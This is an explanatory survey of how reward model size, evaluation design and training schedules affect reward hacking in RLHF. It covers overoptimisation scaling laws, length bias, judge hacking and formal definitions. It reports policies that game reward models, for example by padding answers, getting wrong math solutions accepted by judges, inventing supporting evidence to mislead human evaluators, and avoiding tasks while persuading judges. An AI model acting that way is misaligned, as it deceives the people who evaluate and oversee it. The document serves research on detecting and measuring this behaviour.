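# How reward model complexity and training schedules affect reward hacking in RLHF

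## Reward models, policies and how reward hacking arises

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which one they will pick, and the language model then trains to score well with that second model. The method suits tasks such as summarising a post, where most readers can tell a good answer from a poor one but nobody can write a formula for the difference. An early version appeared in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), where a person compared short segments of an agent's behaviour because the environment supplied no reward. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey by Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), calls RLHF the central method for fine-tuning the leading language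 models.

In RLHF, the policy is the language model being trained, and the reward model scores its responses. Because the reward model imitates human judgement imperfectly, its score is only a proxy reward. The policy can raise this proxy reward by answering better or by exploiting the reward model's errors without doing the intended task, which is called reward hacking. How soon and how badly reward hacking occurs may depend on the reward model's complexity and on the order and timing of training.

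### From comparisons to a trained policy

OpenAI's InstructGPT shows the steps. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the pretrained model GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with example answers from hired labellers, which gave them a starting policy. Labellers then ranked four to nine sampled responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of $K$ responses yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so nine responses give 36 comparisons.

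To build the reward model, the team took a fine-tuned copy of the language model, removed the final layer, which produces word probabilities, and trained the rest to output a single number. The training rests on the Bradley-Terry model of choice. For a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, it sets

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

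where $r$ is the score and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a labeller prefers either response; a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

This loss depends only on the margin, which is the gap between the two scores. A pair with a small margin is a hard pair. The loss weights each pair's gradient in proportion to $1-\sigma(\text{margin})$, so a pair that the model already ranks correctly with a margin of 3 gets about a tenth of the weight of a pair with a margin of 0. As training goes on, hard and mislabelled pairs account for a growing share of each update.

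The policy then trains on a further set of prompts that need no human labels. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The second term penalizes the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures, in nats, how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) uses this penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its answers close to those the reward model was trained on.

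*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the exact solution to this objective, in which the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. The exponent matters for reward hacking because it turns small errors in the score into large errors in behaviour when the penalty is weak (small $\beta$). For example, if $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reward model overrates one response by 0.5, the best policy favours that response over a correctly scored one by an extra factor of $e^{5}$, about 148.

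Four procedures do the optimising in most of the relevant experiments.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Ouyang and colleagues used, samples responses, compares each reward with a separate value model's prediction, and makes responses that exceed the prediction more likely. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) adds a clip to each update, so that once the ratio of new to old probability leaves the range $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$, moving it further out does not improve the training objective.

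*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the value model. GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If every response in the group earns the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It rearranges the exact solution above so that $\beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ serves as the score in the Bradley-Terry loss. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) left open how overoptimisation would appear in this setting.

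Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ responses from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing any weights. Its KL divergence from the starting policy depends on $n$ alone and equals $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so choosing the best of 1,000 responses gives a divergence of only about 6 nats.

### Why the reward model errs

Stiennon and colleagues attributed the problem to their reward model's limited capacity and to its training data, a small number of comparisons from a narrow range of summaries. Capacity is how complex a function a model can learn. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the problem in statistical terms. A reward model that cannot fit people's preferences has approximation error, and one that overfits its training data has estimation error. Lambert treats it as an open question which error produces which failure, and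 the answer determines how useful a larger reward model is.

Preference labels also contain errors. The labellers who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some groups of labellers and tested them on others, the models predicted preferences with 72.4% accuracy for labellers in the training set and 69.6% for the rest. The reward models therefore matched labellers' choices almost as often as labellers matched each other's. Random errors average out as comparisons accumulate, but errors that labellers share do not. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robotic hand whose trainers judged it from two-dimensional images of a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to place itself in the viewers' line of sight to an object, where it appeared to be grasping it. More reward model capacity would not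 obviously help in such a case, since a model that predicts human judgments better would also reproduce their shared mistakes more accurately.

The last source of error grows during training. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons involved responses from the supervised starting policies, and only some involved responses from policies already trained with PPO. As the policy moves away from its starting point, the reward model has to score text unlike anything in its data. Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies against one reward model, with weaker and stronger penalties, and asked people to compare the summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, their quality fell but the predicted quality did not, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. Overoptimisation is training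 past the point where true quality stops rising and starts to fall. Experiments often use a gold reward, the score of a stronger reference evaluator, in place of true quality.

### One learned error: longer answers score higher

The best-documented error of this kind is a preference for longer text. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model of Stiennon and colleagues was good at recognising small improvements to a summary, but when the improvement made the summary shorter, it scored the better version higher only 62.6% of the time, whereas people chose that version 76.4% of the time.

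Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how such an error affects a policy. They trained 7-billion-parameter policies with PPO on three preference datasets. On WebGPT, a set of long-form questions and answers, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (word pieces). They then sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose among answers of similar length. This rise made up 2% of the total gain in reward on WebGPT, 27% on a dialogue dataset and 53% on technical questions, where the answers were already close to the length limit. They also replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, up to a target. The resulting WebGPT policy won 56% of comparisons against the starting policy, and the ordinary PPO policy won 58%. However, language models judged these comparisons, and Singhal and colleagues warned that such graders may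 themselves be biased towards longer answers.

Length bias persists even in reward models trained to eliminate it, for which *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations between length and score of 0.27 to 0.47. The bias is hard to remove partly because length carries information about which answer people prefer. They often want the more detailed answer, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges, and more detail takes more words. Growing answer length doesn't always indicate a faulty reward model. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports that answers also lengthen when the reward is an automatic check of correctness, because more reasoning slightly improves the policy's chance of being right.

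Reward hacking is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguished several mechanisms behind the law in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, and a reward model that overrates length can display three of them.

Take noise first, which they call regressional Goodhart. Let the proxy reward be true quality plus an independent random error. Answers with the highest proxy scores will tend to be good, and will also tend to be answers that the error happened to favour, such as those that are long for no particular reason. If both parts follow a normal distribution, the expected gain in true quality is the gain in the proxy multiplied by

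$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}.$$

When true quality and the proxy's error have equal variances, half of every apparent gain is real, so true quality keeps rising as long as the proxy does. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derived this result for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and concluded that well-behaved noise, in which extreme errors are rare, could not by itself explain the decline they observed in gold reward. Noise with more frequent extreme errors might explain it, since *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if such errors are common enough, quality and proxy become negatively correlated among the top-scoring options.

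Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart, the out-of-distribution form, and use length as an example. Suppose every answer in the comparison data is between 50 and 300 tokens long, and longer answers are usually better. A reward model may learn that longer is always better. At 900 tokens, the answer is mostly padding, but its score still rises with length. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen. The learned rule may be too simple, like a straight line fitted to data that curve slightly, in which case a reward model with more capacity could learn the curve. Or the rule may be right throughout the data, but the relationship between length and quality may change outside that range. If nothing in the data resembles a 900-token answer, a reward model can't learn what happens at that length, whatever its capacity, but new comparisons might help.

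In the causal form, length and quality go together only because something else produces both, as when a more informative answer is both better and longer. A policy that adds words without adding information raises the score but not the quality. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the post in which Garrabrant first drew these distinctions, points out that this failure does not occur when one only selects among naturally occurring cases. By that reasoning, best-of-$n$ should suffer less from it than PPO or GRPO, because a long answer from the starting policy is probably long for the usual reasons, whereas reinforcement learning can teach a policy to add words that carry no information.

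In adversarial Goodhart, Manheim and Garrabrant's remaining type, an agent games the measure to pursue its own goals. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this, and cautioned that their results might not hold for models that could.

Correcting the length error directly has proved difficult. Singhal and colleagues rebalanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers were no longer preferred more often. The correlation between length and score within a batch fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is close to chance. Li and colleagues found that subtracting a fixed penalty for each token lets the policy gain reward by giving extremely short answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that when a reward model relies on several correlated surface features, suppressing one shifts optimization pressure onto the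 others. This is a reason to consider the whole reward model and the training process, not only individual corrections.

### What "complexity" and "schedule" can mean

A reward model can be complex in its parameter count, the form of its output, or the number of models that share the scoring, and evidence about one kind of complexity does not carry over to the others.

Parameter count is the usual indicator of capacity. Ouyang and colleagues used 6-billion-parameter reward models even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, partly to save computation and partly because training a reward model as large as the policy could be unstable. In the length example, extra parameters might let a reward model represent a rule such as "longer is better until the question has been answered".

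Reward models of the same size can differ in the form of their output. An ordinary reward model outputs a single number, while others, such as *RM-R1* (2025), reason in writing before giving a verdict. Written reasoning can help the reward model detect problems such as later paragraphs that repeat the first. It also gives the policy new ways to exploit the reward model, such as phrasing that sways its reasoning.

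Several reward models can also score each response as an ensemble, which Lambert lists among the remedies for overoptimisation. Averaging their scores cancels errors that the models make independently. But if all the models learned from the same comparisons, and longer answers won too often in those comparisons, they will all score longer answers too highly, and averaging won't correct this.

"Schedule" also needs a careful definition. A 2009 paper on curriculum learning by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues is a standard machine learning reference for the idea that the order of training examples matters in its own right. They trained one network to classify geometric shapes, starting with regular ones such as squares and circles before adding more varied ones, and trained a language model on a vocabulary that grew in steps. Both did better than networks trained on the full task from the start.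 They suggested that easy examples present a smoothed version of the problem, which guides learning towards a better solution of the full one.

That argument assumes that easy and hard examples point to the same solution, which may not hold for a reward model. If the comparisons run from large margins to small ones, and the large-margin pairs also differ most in length, this easy-to-hard order could teach the model early and firmly to score responses by length. Even a modest change in how the comparisons are presented can matter. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because each response appeared in several updates. Keeping all the pairs from one ranking in the same update prevented the overfitting.

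Developers can separately vary the order of prompts for the policy while the reward model stays frozen. This order determines which tasks the policy meets while it is still weak, and so which ways of earning reward it finds first. Developers can also change the reward during the run, either by collecting new comparisons on the current policy's responses and retraining the reward model, as Ouyang and colleagues did to some extent, or by adding and removing parts of the reward in stages. Of these schedules, only retraining trains the reward model on the 900-token answers it has been overrating.

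Any of these choices might delay hacking without reducing it. A schedule could postpone the onset, the first training step at which a stated share of outputs exploits the reward, and still leave the policy just as exploitative by the end of the run. The choices might also interact. A curriculum could help a small reward model that struggles with hard pairs but do nothing for a large one, and frequent retraining could make a large reward model unnecessary. Some of the best evidence on schedules comes from coding and mathematics, where the reward is verifiable: it comes from an automatic check, such as a unit test or a known answer. Such a check has no model capacity to vary. The questions are therefore which forms of complexity and which schedules delay reward hacking, which of them reduce it, and whether a schedule's effect depends on the reward model.

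## How reward hacking is measured

To tell whether a new reward model or schedule reduces reward hacking or only delays it, researchers need a measure of quality that the policy does not train on. Human judges would have to make many comparisons, because the differences are often small and researchers need to follow them through a whole training run. Gao and colleagues therefore used a large model instead of people, and many later experiments copy their design.

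### A large model in place of people

Gao and colleagues treated the scores of the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model as the truth. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, each pair to the same prompt, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They set aside a tenth of these comparisons for validation and used the rest to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then either trained a policy against one proxy or used it to select the best of $n$ responses, while the gold model scored the same responses without influencing training or selection. Because every label came from the gold model, any disagreement between the two scores is an error of the proxy.

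The raw scores need to be adjusted before they can be compared, because the Bradley-Terry loss determines only the differences between scores. Gao and colleagues shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, scaled the gold scores to a variance of one, and recalibrated the proxies. The gold and proxy scores can then be plotted on the same axes against the policy's KL divergence from its starting point.

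Researchers read three quantities off such curves:

- The proxy-gold gap is the proxy score minus the gold score for the same policy, or how much of the apparent improvement is missing.
- The gold peak is the highest gold score the policy reaches.
- The KL divergence at the peak is how far the policy can move before further optimisation does harm.

Suppose a policy scores 1.2 on the proxy and 0.9 on gold at 10 nats, then 2.0 on the proxy and 0.5 on gold at 30 nats. The gap has grown from 0.3 to 1.5. If gold reward was never higher than 0.9, it peaked at 10 nats. Random error in the proxy opens a gap even while gold reward is still rising, so the gap alone does not show that training did harm. A fall in gold reward after its peak does show harm, but it can be seen only if the run is long enough to pass the peak.

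### KL divergence as a measure of optimisation

The KL formula for best-of-$n$ comes from a short calculation. Rank every response the starting policy could give by its proxy score, and let $u$ be a response's position in that ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single random response has a uniformly distributed $u$. The best of $n$ has density $nu^{n-1}$, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

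For $n=64$, the divergence is $4.16-0.98$, or about 3.2 nats, compared with 5.9 for $n=1{,}000$. It grows so slowly that it reached only 10 nats in Gao and colleagues' largest test, which used 60,000 samples.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers treat as exact, is an upper bound. The calculation assumes that the policy almost never gives the same response twice. If only two responses are possible, each with probability one half, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats, however large $n$ becomes. The paper also shows that when no response has a probability above $\delta$, the formula is too high by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. With $n=64$ and $\delta$ at one in a million, that is less than 0.01 nats. The formula is therefore safe to use for summaries and essays but can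 be badly wrong for one-word answers.

Using KL divergence to compare optimisation methods is a more serious problem. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning required far more KL than best-of-$n$, both to reach the peak in gold reward and to pass it. Best-of-$n$ stays close to the starting policy, while each step of reinforcement learning builds on the last, and some of the changes have nothing to do with reward. A change in phrasing can increase KL without affecting proxy or gold reward, and a small, targeted change can alter the policy's behaviour a great deal. A peak at 6 nats under best-of-$n$ and one at 30 nats under PPO therefore don't show that PPO is safer. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward. The KL divergence at the peak is useful for comparing reward models under a single optimiser.

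### When the gold evaluator makes the same mistakes

These measurements depend on the gold evaluator, which is itself a learned model. If it shares an error with the proxy, exploiting that error raises both scores. The measured gap between them is then too small, and the gold score peaks too late or never.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, showed how easily reward models can share errors. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times into a reward model. The 25 reward models for a given task and size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when one of them picked the best of several responses, reward models from the same pretraining run scored the pick higher than those from other runs. This difference remained in the larger models. Gao and colleagues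 used the GPT-3 architecture for both their gold model and their proxies, and named correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not carry over to real preferences. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, faced a similar problem with the larger reward model that served as their true reward. They did not train a policy directly on it as a benchmark, because with enough optimisation pressure a policy could hack it too.

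Replacing the gold score with a win rate doesn't remove the problem. A win rate is the share of prompts on which an evaluator, usually another language model, prefers the policy's response to a baseline's. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies against small judges and used the much larger gpt-oss-120b as the gold evaluator. One policy earned very high gold scores, which kept rising through training. It also won about 90% of comparisons on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, as judged by GPT-4.1. But when Liu and colleagues read more than 100 of its responses, they found that the policy consistently avoided the task and gave the judge reasons to approve. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so the benchmark was a less independent check than it seemed.

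A second evaluator helps more when its errors differ from the first one's. Eisenstein and colleagues' main evaluator was trained on the same preference data as their proxies, so they added a model that had never seen those data, showed it each pair of responses in both orders and took a majority vote. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that judges can share errors if their training data, architectures or preference signals are related. Conclusions can also depend on the choice of evaluator. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used a 32-billion-parameter model to judge pairwise contests between their policies, then ranked the policies by Elo, a rating computed from many such contests. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

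### Counting hacked outputs

Where software can recognise an exploit, researchers can simply count. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, trained policies on coding problems with known loopholes. The reward there is verifiable, not learned, and a detector sorts each output into correct, hacking or other. If $H_t$ is the share of outputs that hack at step $t$, the onset is

$$t_\tau=\min\{t: H_t\ge\tau\}.$$

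Deng and colleagues set the threshold $\tau$ to 0.5, so onset is the first step at which at least half of the outputs hack. If a run never reaches the threshold, its final step is recorded as its onset, which makes it indistinguishable from a run that reached the threshold at the very end. Onset also varies a lot between repeated runs of the same recipe. When Deng and colleagues used five runs to estimate the median onset of five others, the estimate was off by 24% on average. A single run per schedule is therefore very weak evidence about which schedule delays hacking.

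When the reward comes from a judge, software often has no exploit to recognise, so researchers need tasks with known answers. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used grade-school mathematics problems. The judge saw the problem and the policy's solution, but not the correct answer, and the reward was the judge's confidence that the solution was right. Before training, Wang fixed an acceptance threshold at the level where the judge accepted 80% of correct solutions. The judge's false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong solutions it accepts at that threshold.

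Every judge accepts some wrong solutions before the policy has learned anything from it. Wang therefore defined the fooled fraction, which leaves out the initial rate $\mathrm{FPR}_0$:

$$h=\frac{\mathrm{FPR}-\mathrm{FPR}_0}{1-\mathrm{FPR}_0}.$$

The measure $h$ is the increase in the judge's false-positive rate, the share of wrong solutions it accepts, divided by the largest increase possible from the starting rate. It is 0 when training has not changed the rate and 1 when the judge accepts every wrong solution. With a 7-billion-parameter judge from the Qwen family and a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, the false-positive rate rose from 22% to 54%, so $h=(0.54-0.22)/0.78$, or about 0.41. Onset in this study is the first step at which $h$ stays at or above a threshold for two consecutive five-step windows. The plateau is the average of $h$ over steps 101 to 150.

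Onset and plateau can lead to different conclusions about how well a judge resists hacking. Wang trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy against two judges of about 3 billion parameters each. The value of $h$ reached 0.5 at about step 26 against the Qwen judge and about step 39 against the Llama judge. By onset, the Llama judge looks clearly better, since it delayed hacking by about 13 steps. But the plateaus were practically the same, at 0.82 and 0.83, and the fooled fraction for the Llama judge kept rising after step 150.

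The estimated onset of hacking also depends on the threshold. Against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the estimated onset at $h=0.5$ was step 90 for the larger policy and step 192 for the smaller one, but at $h=0.3$ the onsets were almost the same, at steps 45 and 49. The 0.5 threshold is just above the level at which $h$ settled for this judge, so small fluctuations determined when a run crossed it, and three of the smaller policy's four runs never did. An onset is most informative when the threshold is well below the level at which $h$ settles.

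Grading against known answers can still produce errors, because software has to find the final answer in the policy's text. Of 300 checked solutions that the judge had accepted and the software had marked wrong, 5.7% were the software's mistakes. Most of these mistakes came from one pairing of policy and judge, where they made hacking look more common than it was.

### Human audits and surface signs

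The same calculation can use people instead of the judge. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to check a policy's outputs from before and after training, on tasks where the right answer was known. In one task, the policy answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether it was right. After training against a reward model built from public chatbot comparisons, human approval rose by 9.4 percentage points while correctness hardly changed. On questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, the evaluators' false-positive rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The policy had learned to select or invent supporting evidence.

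Approval from hurried readers is thus another proxy, and a human audit is limited by the auditors' time and information. Liu and colleagues could spot their policy's trick by reading its outputs because the trick was blatant. The exploits in Wang's study were less obvious. For example, one accepted solution was right at every step except the last, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. To find an error like that, an auditor has to check the reasoning line by line or know the answer.

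Surface signs are the easiest to measure because they require no gold evaluator. Researchers can track average length, the share of phrases that a response repeats, or how often responses follow a stock format. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists wordiness, flattery, excessive politeness and formatting tricks among the usual signs. Length can change in either direction, depending on the reward. Eisenstein and colleagues found that summaries became too long when the reward was overall quality and too short when it was factual accuracy. A change in length or format is a reason to look more closely, but its absence proves little, because some hacking leaves no such sign. In one of Wang's experiments with a small judge, the wrong solutions that fooled the judge averaged 186 tokens, compared with 183 for the other solutions.

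### Two formal definitions

So far, "hacking" has meant whatever a given study measures. Two definitions are meant to make the term exact, but they classify common cases differently. Both use $J(\pi)$, the average reward that a policy $\pi$ earns.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define a property of two reward functions. A proxy and a true reward are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

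$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)<J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi)>J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. For example, suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy from 0 to 1 and lowers the true reward from 2 to 1. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

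That harmless case depends on the robot having only a few fixed plans. Skalse and colleagues proved that when the options include all policies that choose actions with probabilities, as language models do, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Practically every learned reward model is hackable by this standard, including the best ones, so the definition can't be used to rank reward models by risk. Skalse and colleagues call it arguably too strict and note that a hackable reward may not lead to hacking in practice.

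Laidlaw and colleagues start from the policy that exists before optimisation. A reward function counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward on that base policy's behaviour, which excludes rewards that never made sense. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy:

$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi)<J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{base}}).$$

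In the paper's RLHF experiment, the true reward fell from 16.4 for the base policy to 9.2 after training without any penalty for moving away from that policy, which clearly meets the definition of reward hacking.

If gold reward starts at 0, peaks at 1.0 and ends at 0.4 while the proxy reward climbs throughout, the decline from 1.0 to 0.4 is overoptimisation. It also proves that the proxy and gold rewards are a hackable pair under Skalse and colleagues' definition. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, hacking occurs only if the final policy has a lower gold reward than the initial one, so this run does not count. That threshold suits a developer deciding whether training was worth doing at all, but it is too lenient for comparing two training schedules, because one could lose most of its gain and still not count as hacking.

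Neither definition covers a run in which true reward stays flat. Wang's 1.5-billion-parameter policy solved 61% of held-out problems both before training against the 7-billion-parameter judge and at step 150, while the judge came to accept far more of its wrong solutions. In a control run that differed only in using true correctness as the reward, the same policy improved by 5.4 percentage points, which indicates how much improvement was lost to the hacking. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy showed no clear gain in its control run either, so its flat accuracy could not be attributed to the judge.

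## Reward model size, preference data and the limits of optimisation

Gao and colleagues designed the gold-model experiment to test how far they could optimise a policy against a reward model before quality fell, and how this depended on the reward model's size. In their main runs, the policy had 1.2 billion parameters, and they trained every proxy on the same 90,000 comparisons. Only the proxy's size varied, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They left out two even smaller proxies that barely beat chance. The PPO runs had no KL penalty. Gold reward rose and then fell, and two short equations describe the curves.

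### Equations for the gold reward

Both equations use $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had explained why this is a natural scale. Suppose training changes the policy by a small amount $\delta$. The KL divergence starts at its minimum, zero, so it grows as $\delta^2$. Reward grows as $\delta$, because the starting policy hasn't been tuned for reward and a small change in the right direction raises it. Reward should therefore rise linearly with $d$, and in the paper's runs it roughly did.

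For best-of-$n$, Gao and colleagues found

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),$$

and for reinforcement learning with PPO,

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

$R$ is the average gold reward, set to zero at the starting policy. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from fitting the curves and differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ is the rate at which gold reward rises with $d$, and $\beta$ is the rate at which that gain shrinks as the policy moves further from the starting policy.

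The best-of-$n$ equation is better supported than the PPO equation. Gao and colleagues chose it when they had data only up to $n=1{,}000$, about 6 nats, then tested it with 60,000 samples, reaching 10 nats, and the new points fell close to the curve. The PPO equation is a rougher approximation. Its slope is infinite at the starting point, so it can't be right near there. Replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$ fixes that flaw, but the resulting curve predicted the later part of the runs much worse. A power law, $d(\alpha-\beta d^{\gamma})$, needs a third constant, and its best fits had a small $\gamma$, which makes it nearly identical to the logarithmic curve. Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory equation for the proxy reward itself.

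The equations describe averages over many prompts, and results for a single prompt can look quite different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the response that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest out of 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The top response out of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The top response out of 30,000 was a definition of a pothole, and its gold score of 0.55 was higher than that of "A sponge".

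### Where the peak lies

To find the highest point of the PPO curve, set its slope to zero:

$$R'(d)=\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}.$$

At the peak, $\alpha-\beta\log d^*$ equals $\beta$, so the gold reward is $\beta d^*$. For best-of-$n$, the same step gives $d^*=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and a gold reward of $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$.

The PPO peak is sensitive to $\beta$, as some illustrative (not fitted) values show. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, $d^*$ is $e$, so gold reward peaks at 1.36, at a KL divergence of 7.4 nats. With $\beta=0.4$, it peaks at 1.79, at 20.1 nats. Cutting $\beta$ by a fifth therefore almost triples the KL divergence at the peak and raises the reward by about a third. A modest improvement in the reward model moves the peak this far because $d^*$ depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$. Under the best-of-$n$ equation, the same change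 in $\beta$ would raise the KL divergence at the peak by 56% and the reward by 25%.

The difference is larger still for a developer who trains too long. Under the PPO equation with $\beta=0.5$, gold reward falls back to zero by 55 nats. With $\beta=0.4$, it is 1.48 at the same distance, which is past the peak but retains most of the gain. A lower $\beta$ delays the decline and leaves more gold reward at any distance beyond 1 nat, but for any $\beta$ above zero, the gold reward given by the equation eventually falls without a lower bound.

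The delay is somewhat smaller when measured in training steps than in KL divergence. Without a penalty, the policy's KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. In the example, the peak would come after about 1.65 times as many steps, at 2.7 times the KL divergence.

### Why a larger reward model lowers β

In the PPO runs, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted proxies of every size. Only $\beta$ changed, falling by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in parameter count. In the best-of-$n$ runs, both constants changed smoothly with proxy size, and $\beta$ again fell as the proxies grew.

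Gao and colleagues connect the constants to the types of Goodhart's law. Proxy reward grows roughly linearly with $d$. With well-behaved noise alone, gold reward would also grow linearly but more slowly, so they attribute the shortfall in $\alpha$ to regressional Goodhart. They attribute the bend in the curve, which $\beta$ describes, mostly to extremal Goodhart, the out-of-distribution form. On this reading, a larger reward model has a lower $\beta$ because the rules it has learned generalise better to unfamiliar text. The fits are consistent with that explanation but don't test it.

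*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. They trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, treating the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. Very early in training, a model picked the preferred answer 82% of the time when it was the longer one, but only 57% of the time when it was the shorter one. With more data, accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer was preferred rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training pairs, while accuracy on the other pairs held steady. The models' choices correlated less with answer length with more data and with more parameters. When the models picked the best of 256 responses, the 72-billion-parameter model chose shorter ones than the 7-billion-parameter model did.

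Larger reward models thus relied less on "longer is better", a rule prone to extremal Goodhart. They still relied on it too much, since their choices correlated with length more strongly than the human votes did. Picking the best of 256 samples also applies only about 4.5 nats of optimisation, far less than a long PPO run can.

Bai and colleagues had already seen the advantage of size with human comparisons. They split the comparisons in half and trained reward models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters on each half. They then trained policies against models from one half and scored them with models from the other. The training and held-out scores agreed at first, but later the held-out scores were lower. Larger reward models were more robust, while policies trained against small ones ended up scoring poorly on the 52-billion-parameter model. But those policies were as small as their reward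 models, so the poor scores can't be attributed entirely to the reward models. The held-out models may also have shared errors with the ones used in training.

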